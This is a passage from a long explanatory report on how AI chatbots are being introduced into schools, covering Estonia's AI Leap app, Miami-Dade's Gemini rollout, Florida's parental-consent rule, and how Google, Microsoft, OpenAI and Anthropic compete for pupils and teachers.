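Estonia now treats younger children much as Iceland does. In the 2026–27 school year, AI Leap is expanding to vocational schools and a new tenth grade, and plans to add 38,000 pupils. It is also offering tools and training to as many as 15,000 teachers in basic schools, which teach up to grade 9, but their pupils still can't use Iti. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that some people regard this as stalling. Visak told the paper that the foundation knows these pupils use AI on a massive scale. Laura Kalda, the foundation's chief operations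 officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that it was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary pupils, because it doesn't expect them to have the necessary critical thinking yet (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*).

### How much a small country can ask for

Estonian has about a million speakers, and 20,000 school accounts add almost nothing to OpenAI's revenue. Estonia still got a customised product, so its bargaining power must have come from something other than the size of its market.

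Estonia's bargaining power probably comes partly from its reputation. Its pupils do better on PISA than almost any others in Europe, and its digital government is well known, so suppliers can cite their work there when selling to other education ministries. Suppliers can also run a trial across the whole country. OpenAI worked with the University of Tartu and Stanford to develop its tools for measuring learning, is testing them on Estonian pupils, and intends to release them to schools worldwide.

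Estonia was also able to turn suppliers down. Its schools couldn't legally use the app in lessons until the law changed, and the country was talking to four suppliers at once. The ministry and its partners pay for the programme, so they can demand more than a country that accepts a donation. India's half a million licences came from OpenAI, and Kazakhstan's came from a financial company that had its own interest in getting teachers to log in.

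Estonia won less from OpenAI than it first appears. OpenAI doesn't train its models on ChatGPT Edu conversations anyway, so its promise to Estonia not to do so adds little. Changing the app's behaviour through written instructions takes OpenAI little effort. Estonia's own lawmakers made the rule that treats chats as private correspondence.

Estonia's most valuable gain may be its expertise, much of which it would not have built by only handing out licences. It now has 19 written criteria for a good AI tutor, developers who know how to adjust a model, and tests from the Estonian Language Institute of how well different models handle the country's language and culture. It could use all of this with Gemini or an open model if OpenAI became too expensive.

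The dependence remains, and AI Leap paid the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess its risks in the first half of 2026. The summary on AI Leap's website lists 12 risks, including a price rise that strains the state budget, a service failure that disrupts lessons, and a foreign company's product that passes on values in conflict with Estonia's. The experts also warned that a replacement built in Estonia might be worse and less secure. The assessment began on 22 January, days before pupils across the country got the app, so it came too late to influence the original choice of supplier.

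Other small countries could probably get similar terms if they have something to offer in return, such as good researchers or an admired school system. They would find it harder to get terms that cost a supplier a lot of money, such as a guaranteed price for ten years. Estonia also had the advantage of being early. OpenAI will be less interested in the twentieth country to ask for its own version than in the first, although the twentieth could copy much of what Estonia has done.

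### The ordinary chatbot a tab away

The simplest objection to the Estonian app is that pupils don't have to use it. Visak raised this objection before the launch, telling ERR News that pupils already had a device that answers everything. He wondered why pupils would choose a state-backed alternative that responds with "annoying questions". Aivo Vaske, an AI expert interviewed for the same article, predicted that pupils would turn to other models whenever the app didn't directly help with their homework.

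The first year mostly supports them. Seven in ten of the invited pupils didn't open the app in May, and those who complained about it made the complaints Visak had expected. The app competes with the tools pupils use at home, because a pupil has to choose one or the other for any particular essay, though Visak has argued that AI Leap isn't trying to compete with them. He told Eesti Elu that doing so would be "a pointless effort".

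About 5,700 pupils used the app in May, and if it helps them, €4 million may have been well spent despite the low use. The more serious problem is that a voluntary app could mostly help the pupils who need it least. Apolitical describes a fear that AI will widen the gap between pupils who already study well and pupils who let it think for them. In Luks's interviews, the pupils most at risk used AI superficially and cared mainly about getting the result, so they have the least reason to choose a chatbot that makes them work.

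Jaan Aru, the Tartu scientist who leads the impact study, said in November, "If a person doesn't think or make an effort, it isn't learning." He accepts that pupils may not prefer the kind of help that teaches them more. He also blames competition for their time, citing figures that about 40% of pupils spend at least four hours a day on social media.

Teachers can influence a pupil's choice between Iti and ordinary ChatGPT more than programmers can. A pupil graded on an essay written at home does better, in the short run, with ChatGPT. If the pupil has to explain the argument or write the final version in class, an hour with Iti becomes useful preparation. On that view, the share of teachers who have changed their assessment matters more to the programme than the number of accounts. That share is 31% and hardly grew during the year.

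AI Leap is also preparing to change the app. Visak said in November that an app that only asks questions may not appeal to pupils enough, and the plan for 2026–27 includes more flexible behaviour and closer links to the Estonian curriculum. He also mentioned AI agents tailored to the pupil and the subject. An app that gives more answers would probably keep more pupils, but it would also be closer to the free product they already have. One compromise would be to show a full solution only after the pupil has made a serious attempt. The trial could test this by randomly assigning some pupils to that version and the rest to the current one.

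## Miami-Dade: Google's Gemini for 100,000 high-school students

Miami-Dade County Public Schools, the third-largest school district in the United States, blocked chatbots in 2023. Two years later it began giving Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students, about five times as many as Estonia invited to use its app. Miami-Dade chose Gemini after testing chatbots already on the market, whereas Estonia had OpenAI adapt ChatGPT first. Google's announcements about the district give the number of students with access to Gemini, but not how many use it or any effect on their learning. A new state rule will also require students to have a parent's permission by July 2027.

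### From a block to a shortlist

After the block, Daniel Mateo, the assistant superintendent for innovation, began to consider how chatbots could help staff, such as by summarising reports for principals and suggesting lesson ideas. *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025), a New York Times article republished by the Miami public radio station WLRN, says Mateo then reasoned that if the district trained its teachers, they could show pupils how to use chatbots to learn rather than to cheat.

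Technology staff spent months assessing nearly a dozen tools for accuracy, privacy and fairness. Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did best. Members of Mateo's team also posed as teenage hackers and typed rude comments to see whether the chatbots would produce racist, violent or sexually explicit replies.

Any district could copy this kind of testing without spending much. But companies update their models often, so a chatbot that passes one year may behave differently the next. The criteria that WLRN lists also don't include the effect on learning. Staff could hardly have measured that in a few months, and there was little outside research to draw on. RAND, an American research organisation, judged at the time that generative AI was unlikely to be producing measurable improvements in teaching and learning.

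Mateo said the district chose Gemini partly for its content and privacy protections for teenagers, including Google's commitment not to train its models on what students type. OpenAI makes a similar commitment for ChatGPT Edu, so the content controls for under-18s probably mattered more in the decision.

District staff ran the selection, with limited supervision from the school board. In a March 2024 measure, the Miami-Dade County School Board asked the superintendent to find out how much AI the district was using and to explain how staff chose AI products for pupils and teachers. This division of labour is common in American districts, where board members are rarely able to compare chatbots themselves.

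None of Google's announcements about Miami-Dade gives a price. According to PhoneArena's *Google will not use data shared by school accounts to improve Gemini*, Google offers Gemini with added data protection free to schools that use its education software, so the district may have paid nothing extra for the chatbot. It probably spent more on staff time. Two hours of training for each of the district's 17,000 teachers would take 34,000 hours, roughly what 20 full-time teachers work in a year.

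### Who can switch Gemini on

A district that uses Google's software for email, documents and classwork already has an account for every pupil, with an age setting. Pupils can open Gemini with that account, without installing anything. Many American schools also use Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system, so pupils are signed in to Google as soon as they start work. A company whose software the district doesn't already use has to pass a new privacy review and then set up tens of thousands of accounts. Microsoft has the same advantage as Google in districts that use its software.

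The district's Google administrator, usually someone in the technology department, turns Gemini on. Google tells teachers that only the administrator can enable or restrict an app for a particular user. The administrator is also responsible for adding extra services once parents have consented.

An administrator can give pupils under 18 access to Gemini inside Google Classroom, the software in which teachers set and collect work, by changing a few settings. According to Google, the administrator must check that each user has the role of student, turn on Gemini in Classroom, and turn on the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook (Google's tool for studying a chosen set of documents) or both. When the product is free, there may be no purchase for the school board to vote on. A district can therefore give a chatbot to 100,000 children with far less public discussion than it would need to buy them textbooks.

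### Students first, rules later

Miami-Dade prepared its staff, though not all of them in time. The district set up the AI Institute, which offers teachers dozens of live online sessions. In one of them, Tejeda explained how chatbots generate text and warned that they can be biased, put privacy at risk and make things up. She told teachers to read everything closely before showing it to children, because the teacher has to be the "final barrier". She then showed them how to write detailed requests, such as one for a ten-question quiz on two-digit division for fifth-graders.

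By May 2025 the district had trained more than 1,000 educators, equal to about 6% of its teachers. High-school staff may have been overrepresented, but many students must have received Gemini before all their teachers had any training. That October, Google's chief technologist for learning said in *Partnering to power Miami’s AI-ready future* that the company was providing its own AI course to all 18,000 of the district's teachers (Gomes, 2025). He didn't report how many had finished it.

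Mateo also gave live demonstrations to nearly 400 principals. When he asked Gemini to write an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, it offered to help structure one. When he asked how to make a bomb, it displayed a warning in red. He tested only the most obvious requests, and a determined pupil will reword the request or use a personal account.

The district wrote its rules after the rollout had begun. Local high schools tested Gemini with students in spring 2025, but that August officials told the board that they still had no formal framework for staff or students, according to Axios' *AI "is here." Miami-Dade Public Schools wants to create guidelines*. On 12 August the board approved Miami-Dade County School Board's *Developing Districtwide Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* (2025), which gave the superintendent until 1 October to propose:

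- guidance for teachers and students, including a tiered framework that runs from no AI on some tasks to full integration on others;
- any changes needed to make the penalties for misuse consistent;
- material for families about what the district expects at school and at home.

Roberto Alonso, the board member behind the measure, argued that the district had to "move at the same speed as AI is moving" (WLRN, *AI in schools*, 2025). But until there was a common framework, a student could use Gemini the same way in two classes and break the rules in only one. A tiered framework is a good remedy because it lets a teacher attach a rule to each assignment, though it would have been more useful in the spring.

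### Presidents, Greek tragedy and the SAT

Southwest Miami Senior High, a school of about 2,500 students, was among the first to test the chatbot. Tracy Lowd, who teaches social studies there, had her 11th-graders read about John F. Kennedy and discuss his policies. She then told them to have Gemini act as Kennedy and explain the "new frontier", his programme of economic and social policies. The students had to judge whether the imitation matched the speeches they had studied. They found it awkward and weird, but credible.

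This is a sensible use of a chatbot that makes mistakes, because the students' task is to find them. It works only because the students had already read about Kennedy; otherwise they would have had no way to tell a good imitation of him from a bad one.

Maria Chirino, an English teacher at the same school, used Gemini for feedback. Her 10th-graders, who had been reading *Oedipus Rex*, each wrote a paragraph on whether people have free will and pasted it into Gemini along with her grading standards. She had expected students to have the chatbot write the paragraph for them, but after trying the exercise with an older class, she found that they liked being able to revise right away instead of waiting a day or two for her comments.

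WLRN describes only one result in detail, and it is less encouraging. Karen Valdeon, 16, argued in her paragraph that people have free will. Gemini gave it five out of five and said it "didn't notice any major errors". The paragraph may well have deserved full marks, but they gave her no reason to revise it, which was the purpose of the exercise. Chirino collected the paragraphs to grade herself and planned to review Gemini's assessments too. If she and her colleagues recorded both sets of marks for a few hundred paragraphs, the district would learn with little extra work whether Gemini's marks are too high.

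Other uses are more routine. Teachers use Gemini to make quizzes and answer keys, and students use it to make study materials or get help while the teacher is busy with someone else, according to THE Journal's *4 Ways Schools Are Using Google AI Tools* (2025). It also translates and defines words for students still learning English, according to Valle's *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education* (2025). Valle runs Google's schools business in Florida, so this is the supplier's description, but chatbots are good at translation.

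In February 2026 the district added full-length practice exams for the SAT, a test that many American universities use in admissions. Miami-Dade County Public Schools (2026) said that all its high-school students could take them free in Gemini, with personalised feedback and content from The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company. This may be the programme's strongest case for the chatbot, because families otherwise pay a lot for such help and students gain nothing by having Gemini answer the practice questions.

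The district and Google are also testing more ambitious tools. Gomes described a pilot of a tutor that would keep a digital "wallet" of what each student knows and use it to personalise lessons throughout their education. Another pilot would help administrators interpret data. The Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Future-Ready Education* (2025), a request for state money made in December 2025, proposed a trial in Miami-Dade of AI agents that would use live data to prompt help for students in class. The request includes a commitment to "rigorously validate" the idea, which would go further than what Google's announcements offer for Gemini.

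### Google changes the default twice

On 10 August 2026 Google began turning on Gemini in Classroom by default for pupils of all ages. Until then it had done so only for those aged 18 and over, according to SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026), a blog that quotes Google's product bulletin. Administrators could turn it off, but they first had to notice the change, which came as pupils were returning from the summer. Three weeks later, Jiang's *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (2026) reported that schools were still working out whether to allow it.

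In Miami-Dade, the change mattered most for pupils below high school. A year earlier the district had limited Gemini to grades 9 to 12, apart from a few pilots, and its youngest pupils had no access to open AI programs. A district with that policy would have had to check its settings in August to make sure no chatbot appeared beside younger pupils' classwork.

Lawmakers and advocacy groups objected to how widely Google had made its AI available in classrooms, and in November the company changed its approach. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced new school controls and plans to bring Guided Learning, Google's version of study mode, to Search and Classroom. Gemini will be off for school pupils until an administrator turns it on. That default is due in 2027, according to *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026), so until then schools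 that don't want Gemini have to turn it off themselves.

Schools that reject Google's AI tools will also lose Google Search, which now includes AI-generated summaries. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, one of the country's two big teachers' unions, accused Google of "throwing the baby out with the bathwater", according to NewsRadio WIOD's *Google Disables AI By Default In Schools* (2026). Google could presumably offer schools Search without the summaries, since it ran Search that way for more than 20 years. Under the current policy, administrators who want pupils to use Search will have a strong reason to accept the chatbot too.

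### Florida asks the parents

Florida's State Board of Education voted on 16 September 2026 to require parents' permission for using AI in class. Henry Mack, the state's education commissioner, said parents "need to be at the table", according to WFTV's *Parents will have to approve AI usage in Florida schools* (2026). The state had considered letting parents opt out, which would have left Gemini on for every child whose parents did nothing. Under an opt-in rule, not returning the form has the same effect as refusing, even if the parent never saw it.

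The Florida Department of Education's rule, *Internet Safety Policy*, gives districts until 1 July 2027 to comply. Districts must tell parents in plain language what each tool does, and offer an alternative without AI, "substantively comparable" in quality, to pupils whose parents don't opt in. They must also publish a list of approved tools and keep pupils' conversations for at least 30 days so that parents can see them. Tools for children up to grade 5 need an additional review. The rule also bans AI that simulates friendship or tries to meet pupils' emotional needs.

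Providing an alternative will be the hardest part for teachers. If three in ten parents don't return the form, about seven students in a class the size of Lowd's will need something else to do. They could compare Kennedy's speeches with an imitation printed by the teacher. Chirino's instant feedback is harder to replace, because students can't get comments on a paragraph within seconds from an ordinary worksheet. Maya Israel, a University of Florida professor who helped draft the guidelines, told WFTV that the rules would be "tricky" to apply for this reason.

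Florida's rule could also conflict with Google's condition. If Google ties Search to Gemini for individual students or groups of students, those whose parents don't opt in may also lose Google Search at school. Search itself might need permission, since the rule covers generative AI software that schools give students for educational purposes. Districts could avoid the problem by using another search engine, provided it doesn't also generate answers.

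The rule should at least produce better information. Districts will have to report to the state how often and for how long pupils use each tool, figures that Google's announcements leave out. They will also have to review whether each tool improves pupils' results, though this review could be weak because a district may approve a tool that has no independent study behind it. In Estonia, 29% of the pupils with access used the app in a given month. The same share in Miami-Dade would be about 30,000 students, which is still a large programme but much smaller than the headline figure of 100,000.

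### Broward's Copilot and Los Angeles's Ed

Broward County, Miami-Dade's neighbour and the country's sixth-largest district, introduced Copilot for thousands of teachers and other staff, as Singer reported, but did not give it to pupils. That choice now looks convenient, because Florida's permission rule applies only to tools that pupils use. It also means that pupils can't use a school account to have Copilot write work they hand in as their own.

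Broward has kept AI away from pupils, but its school board has still had to debate teachers' use of it. In March 2026 Broward decided to buy MagicSchool AI, which helps teachers plan lessons and write to parents, with a $1.2 million donation. Three months later the board was considering a pause before the tool became mandatory for teachers, according to NewsRadio WIOD's *Broward School Board Considers Pausing AI-powered Educational Program* (2026). Adam Cervera, a board member, wanted to shelve every AI teaching platform until the district had completed a written review and the board had approved safeguards in public. His concerns included pupils' data, cybersecurity and teachers' autonomy. Like Miami-Dade, Broward was considering some of these issues after it had chosen a product.

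In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a custom chatbot that a small start-up called AllHere had built to guide pupils and parents using the district's own records. About three months later AllHere ran into financial trouble and furloughed most of its staff, and the district withdrew the chatbot. The district had already paid the company about $3 million.

A school district can test a chatbot's answers much more easily than it can judge whether a start-up will survive the year. If a supplier fails, the district has to make sure that pupils' records are safe, and it loses both the product and the people who understood it. Losing those people is especially serious with a custom chatbot that nobody else sells. Districts therefore have good reason to prefer a large company's standard product, even if it fits their schools less well. All three of Miami-Dade's finalists came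 from companies that were unlikely to fail during a school year.

A different risk with a large supplier is that it will change the product without asking. AllHere needed Los Angeles far more than Google needs any single district, and Google's new default in August reached schools across the country at once. Derek Moore, the chief technology officer of the school district in Palo Alto, a few miles from Google's headquarters, said of the company's AI changes, "It feels like we're the last to know." In September 2026, Los Angeles restricted all its pupils' use of AI tools for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews its policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

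## How Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for pupils and teachers

Google could put Gemini beside children's classwork in August 2026 because their schools already used its software. More than 150 million pupils and teachers use Google Classroom, according to SmarterArticles. Unlike Google and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic did not supply schools before chatbots. All four now compete for schools mostly by giving their products away.

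### Why companies give chatbots to schools

Subscriptions from teachers alone would not repay the companies' effort. The United States has about four million teachers, according to *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025). If one in ten paid $20 a month, a common price for a chatbot subscription, the companies would share about $96 million a year, which is very little for businesses their size.

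The companies stand to gain more from what pupils buy, or have bought for them, as adults. In *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic bet on classrooms for future AI sales*, the market-research firm eMarketer describes the same strategy at all three companies. They try to reach classrooms first, then expand access and training until using their tool becomes a habit, which they hope students will take to their first job.

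Giving pupils free accounts could be profitable even if few of them later subscribe. As a rough calculation, suppose one pupil in 50 subscribes at $20 a month for ten years because of a chatbot used at school. That subscriber would pay $2,400, or $48 for each of the 50 pupils, before the cost of running the service.

But the calculation should include only pupils whose choice of AI tool the school changed. A teenager who already uses ChatGPT at home, and would have paid for it later anyway, brings OpenAI nothing extra by using it at school. A company with few teenage users therefore has more to gain from schools than OpenAI, although OpenAI may want to stop a competitor from winning over its existing users.

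School accounts make it harder for pupils to switch to another company's product, because by the end of school an account may hold years of essays, notes and conversations that are a nuisance to move. Axios points out that high-school graduates are encouraged to convert their school Google accounts to personal ones. Graduates who convert become ordinary Google customers without ever having had to choose the company.

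Employers buy software for thousands of people at once, so their business is worth more than a graduate's own subscription. An employer choosing between Copilot and Gemini might prefer the one its new staff already know. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because employers also care about price, security and how well a chatbot works with their existing software, and new graduates rarely make that choice.

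### What the Chromebook shows

Google has already won over schools once, with the Chromebook. Manufacturers shipped 3.4 million of these cheap laptops to the education sector in 2014, according to Fortune (2015), which singled out schools as the place where they had caught on. By 2025 Chromebooks made up 59% of the mobile devices shipped to American schools, according to Futuresource Consulting figures reported in a New York Times investigation and summarised in The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn*. The share of devices in use may differ, because the figure covers only new shipments.

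An early marketing campaign called Gone Google helped Google compete for schools. Schools in nine states later published almost identical lines in their handbooks about how Chromebooks empowered students to reach their potential. The schools are unlikely to have written these lines independently. Whatever its source, the wording amounted to an advertisement to parents under the school's name.

Documents that emerged in a child-safety lawsuit in January 2026 show that people at Google had considered the long-term value of schoolchildren as users. One presentation said that winning users early "leads to brand trust and loyalty over their lifetime", according to Roth's *Chromebooks train schoolkids to be loyal customers, internal Google document suggests*. Greenhalgh (2026) quotes NBC News' report on the same documents in *Google’s work in schools aims to create a ‘pipeline of future users,’*.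 An undated slide deck described a scenario in which school administrators moved money from textbooks to YouTube subscriptions.

The most quoted line, from a November 2020 slide, is "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." It appeared beside a 2017 New York Times story, so Google's staff may have been quoting an outsider, though they evidently thought the idea worth repeating. The slides are about laptops and YouTube, so they are only indirect evidence of what Google wants from Gemini.

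It is much less clear whether the plan worked. Many of the children who used Chromebooks in 2014 now have jobs, but most office computers still run Windows. Their employers chose the computers, and years of using Chromebooks at school did not change that. Many of these former pupils surely use Gmail, Google Search and YouTube, but so do people who never used a Chromebook.

The software employers use can also influence what schools choose. Schools taught Microsoft Office partly because employers used it, and Microsoft made that argument to Thailand's government. If the same happens with AI, the company that wins over employers will easily win over schools, and free accounts for pupils will matter less than the suppliers expect.

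The Chromebook shows that a company can dominate schools with a cheap product that schools then find hard to give up. Los Angeles agreed in 2026 to stop giving Chromebooks and iPads to children up to first grade, but the change does not affect older pupils.

### The contest for Generation Alpha

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic made rival offers to schools in January 2026. Axios wrote that whichever company won over schools could shape how Generation Alpha, the children born from about 2010, learns and uses AI for years.

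On 15 January Microsoft announced free AI training and premium software for educators and college students. The offer included ways to cut paperwork in special education and to teach about AI with its video game Minecraft. On 20 January Anthropic announced a partnership with Teach For All, a network of teaching organisations. The next day Google announced SAT practice tests, writing feedback through the education non-profit Khan Academy, and a link between Gemini and its study tool NotebookLM, so that answers could combine web results with teacher-approved material.

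OpenAI and Anthropic competed closely for universities in April 2025. The Verge's *OpenAI and Anthropic are fighting over college students with free AI* reports that Anthropic announced its programme at 8 a.m. on a Wednesday and OpenAI announced a very similar one at 8 a.m. the next day.

The companies mostly talked about helping teachers. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, told Axios that teachers in its programme were "co-architects" who would shape how Claude develops for education. That could make Claude better for schools, and it also gives Anthropic expert advice from many teachers, which would be expensive to buy.

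Tammy Wincup, the chief executive of Securly, said that "youth habits drive markets." She thought most AI companies did want to improve education but also wanted loyalty to their products. Securly sells safety software to schools, so it benefits when schools worry about chatbots, but her account fits Google's slides well.

Technology companies have promised schools better learning and better careers since the late 1970s, first from computers and then from the internet, social media, mobile phones and virtual reality, according to a New York Times article republished by The Star (2026). They now make much the same case for AI. Computer skills turned out to be useful in most jobs, but virtual reality skills so far have not, and schools in 2026 can't be sure whether AI lessons will prove as useful as computer lessons did.

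### What each company offers in late 2026

In the table, "none" means that the company doesn't appear to have published a figure.

| Offer | Price | Who can use it | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini in school accounts and Classroom | Free with Google's school software | Staff, and pupils of any age if the administrator allows it | Over 150 million people use Classroom, none for Gemini |
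| Google: student plan | Free for a year | Students who sign up themselves | None |
| Microsoft: Copilot in school accounts | Free to school districts in Washington state | Staff, and pupils from 13 if the administrator turns it on | None |
| Microsoft: training and premium software | Free | Educators and college students | None |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teachers | Free until mid-2028 | American school staff | 55 school systems added in 2026, with over 100,000 staff |
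| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teens | A consumer product, with no school price | 13- to 17-year-olds at home | None |
| SchoolAI, built on OpenAI's models | SchoolAI pays OpenAI | Pupils, in lessons their teacher sets up | 1 million classrooms by September 2025 |
| Anthropic: Claude for Education | By agreement with each university | University students and staff | None |
| Anthropic: Claude for Teachers | Free until mid-2028 | American school staff | None |
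| Anthropic: Teach For All | Not stated | Teachers in 63 countries | More than 100,000 planned |

Google has quickly lowered its age limit for Gemini. It let teenagers use Gemini on personal accounts from November 2023 but kept it out of their school accounts while it built extra controls, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024). In June 2024 it made Gemini available on school accounts to pupils aged 13 and over, and a year later to pupils of all ages.

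The August 2026 switch to "on by default" affected only schools that had never made a decision about the Classroom setting. Google (2026) told administrators that Gemini in Classroom would stay off wherever a school had already turned it off for students.

The notice also shows the advantage Google gets from running Classroom. When a pupil hovers over an assignment that is due soon, a "Learn with Gemini" option appears. If the pupil chooses a suggested prompt and an assignment, Classroom passes the title, the instructions and the teacher's materials to the chatbot. To get the same help from Claude or ChatGPT, the pupil has to open another site and copy everything in. Most pupils can manage that, but it is easier to use a tool that appears beside the homework.

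Google also markets directly to students through *Gemini for Students*, which offers a free year of a plan with four times the usual usage limits and five terabytes of storage. The storage may do more than the chatbot to keep them as customers, because when the year ends, anyone who has filled it will have to pay, delete files or move them.

Microsoft offers Copilot free to every school district and community college in Washington, its home state. According to Gecker, the offer is part of a $4 billion programme of AI training, research and donated tools. Google has committed $1 billion to AI education and job training, including free Gemini for American high schools. Schools probably gain less than these totals suggest, because Google already gave Gemini to schools that used its education software, and a donated licence costs the supplier far less than its list price.

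Besides offering versions of ChatGPT for teachers and teenagers and making national agreements for ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI earns money from SchoolAI, an American start-up whose lesson software runs entirely on OpenAI's models. Pupils who use it may never see OpenAI's name. A teacher describes an activity to an assistant called Dot, which builds it, and pupils then work through it with a tutor called Sidekick while the teacher watches their conversations. OpenAI's *SchoolAI builds an AI platform that empowers teachers* (2025) says that the software has reached a million classrooms in more than 80 countries, though that could include classrooms that tried it only once.

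Selling models to start-ups such as SchoolAI is an ordinary wholesale business, and the argument that AI companies are capturing future customers hardly applies to it. Pupils get used to Sidekick, which SchoolAI could run on another company's models if they became cheaper or better. As OpenAI's prices fell, SchoolAI's cost for each pupil's lesson space dropped from almost a dollar to a fraction of that. Schools that buy such software get a product made for lessons, but they depend on both a start-up and the AI company behind it. Relying on a start-up, AllHere, went badly for the Los Angeles district.

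Anthropic has the smallest presence in schools. It launched Claude for Teachers on 14 July 2026, giving American school staff its premium service. eMarketer thinks Anthropic is betting that the study mode in Claude for Education, its university edition, will win over educators who worry about critical thinking. In Iceland's national pilot, teachers use Claude or Gemini. Anthropic's agreement with Teach For All is supposed to reach more than 1.5 million students through their teachers. The accusation that technology companies are capturing children as customers fits Anthropic least well, since none of these offers gives school pupils a Claude account.

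### "They use it anyway"

The companies' main reply is that pupils already use chatbots, so schools should teach them to do it well and give them a safer version. OpenAI's *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025) argues that teenagers should have broad access to AI at home, at school and as they prepare for work, and that parents and teachers should be equipped to guide them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has said that teachers should have a "healthy dose of skepticism" about technology companies and that AI might affect critical thinking.

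There are good reasons to offer pupils chatbots through their schools. A school knows how old its pupils are, can control what the chatbot does and gets better data terms than a teenager who signs up alone. Google's rollout of Gemini also supports this approach, because for seven months American teenagers could use it only on personal accounts, which had fewer protections than school accounts.

The companies correctly tell schools that teenagers are using chatbots, but they are partly responsible for that use. Google gives students a free year of its paid plan, and OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers to use at home. Teenagers' chatbot use is therefore not an independent reason for schools to sign agreements with these companies.

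The reply is convincing for Estonian 16-year-olds, nearly all of whom had used AI for learning before their schools offered it, but much weaker for seven-year-olds, whom Google's August default also covered. Few seven-year-olds are likely to be writing essays with ChatGPT at home, so a chatbot in Classroom may well be the first one they use.

A school version also has to be safer in practice. Common Sense Media tested AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, which pupils could reach on school laptops. It produced full answers to all 180 homework assignments in the test, and schools had no setting to stop it. Its answers to more than four in ten history questions changed substantially from one search to the next. The organisation's research institute gave Google's AI search features its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". Common Sense Media said the features failed in all five categories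 of severe harm tested, including missing signs of suicide risk.

Google plans to fix part of this. From January 2027, schools will be able to switch Search off. Where it stays on, it will guide pupils through problems step by step by default. That could help a good deal, but Estonia's experience suggests some pupils will go elsewhere for the answer.

A company can want both to protect children and to win them as customers, and most of what the companies have done fits both motives. How they behave when a school doesn't want the product reveals more about their motives.

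### What happens when a school refuses

In November, Google announced that schools that block its AI tools would lose access to Search. The company said it believed that "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms", according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026). But Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, told reporters that a school that simply wanted AI off had "the choice to not have Search on at all".

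The condition was looser than the first reports implied. According to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026), Google clarified the same day that schools can turn off Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still keep Search. But they can't keep Search without AI Mode and the AI summaries, so a district that wants no generative AI at all has to give up the search engine its pupils use for research.

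According to McNeal, Phillips's explanation was that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". This is hard to accept as a technical reason, because Los Angeles has reportedly been blocking the AI summaries with another company's app since September (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*). Google is already building a separate school version with step-by-step help, so it can't be trying to avoid that work either. It may believe that this version is better for pupils than plain search results, but it has chosen not to let schools decide.

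Critics saw a commercial motive. In *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026), an education-technology critic said that Google was "doubling down" to try to force people to use AI. Lila Byock, who founded the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, called it "bullying". According to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026), Senator Ed Markey said that Google had put schools in an "impossible position". Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the announcement a cynical attempt to "hold school districts hostage" and noted that it came soon after the two largest districts restricted AI.

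These critics are more convincing. If pupils are safer with a school version, that justifies offering schools a chatbot, but not withholding an ordinary search engine from a school that has considered the chatbot and rejected it. Only a company with Google's existing position in schools could set such a condition, and OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing comparable to withhold.

### What the usage figures show

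No public data link pupils' use of a chatbot at school to the products they buy as adults. The available figures are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that free school accounts are less effective at winning pupils than either side of the debate assumes.

Most Estonian pupils were using AI before the national programme began, and by May 2026 fewer than a third of those invited were using the school version. India became ChatGPT's biggest student market even though OpenAI has reported far fewer education licences there than it promised. In both countries, pupils began using AI without their schools providing it. This supports the companies' claim that pupils use chatbots anyway, but also suggests that a school version may not change much about how they use them.

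Pupils seem more likely to use AI when it is built into a product they already use. A Common Sense Media report cited by LA School Report found that roughly three in four American teenagers and slightly younger children make at least some use of the AI summaries in search results. Nobody had to invite them or train their teachers. The comparison with Estonia is loose, because glancing at a summary takes much less effort than opening an app for schoolwork. Still, the finding is a good reason to worry more about default settings than about free licences, and more about Google and Microsoft, which control the software that their chatbots are built into, than about OpenAI and Anthropic.

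The companies could easily collect better evidence. Google presumably knows how many school leavers convert their accounts and how many of those later pay for Gemini. Independent researchers could ask graduates which chatbot they use at work, and compare districts that supplied Gemini with similar districts that supplied Copilot or no chatbot. The first Miami-Dade students to have Gemini for a full school year graduated in the summer of 2026, so the most useful results are probably several years away.

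## Money for teacher training, lesson materials and lobbying

AI companies also pay to train the teachers who decide whether pupils use a chatbot in class. The best-documented American case is the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced on 8 July 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union, which has 1.8 million members, wants the academy to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the country, by 2030. Seventeen months after the launch, the academy doesn't appear to have published how many have taken part.

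Singer discusses the academy in her August 2026 investigation of the technology industry's influence on schools, which she adapted from her book *Coding Kids*. She interviewed more than 100 people in education and technology and read hundreds of school, government and company documents. According to The Next Web, she concluded that a handful of companies had influenced nearly every step of the education supply chain, from teacher training to state law.

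### Who pays for the academy and who controls it

Microsoft is giving $12.5 million over five years, more than half the total. OpenAI is giving $10 million over the same period, but its *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) shows that $2 million of this is engineering support, computing and technical advice. Anthropic offered $500,000, about 2% of the total.

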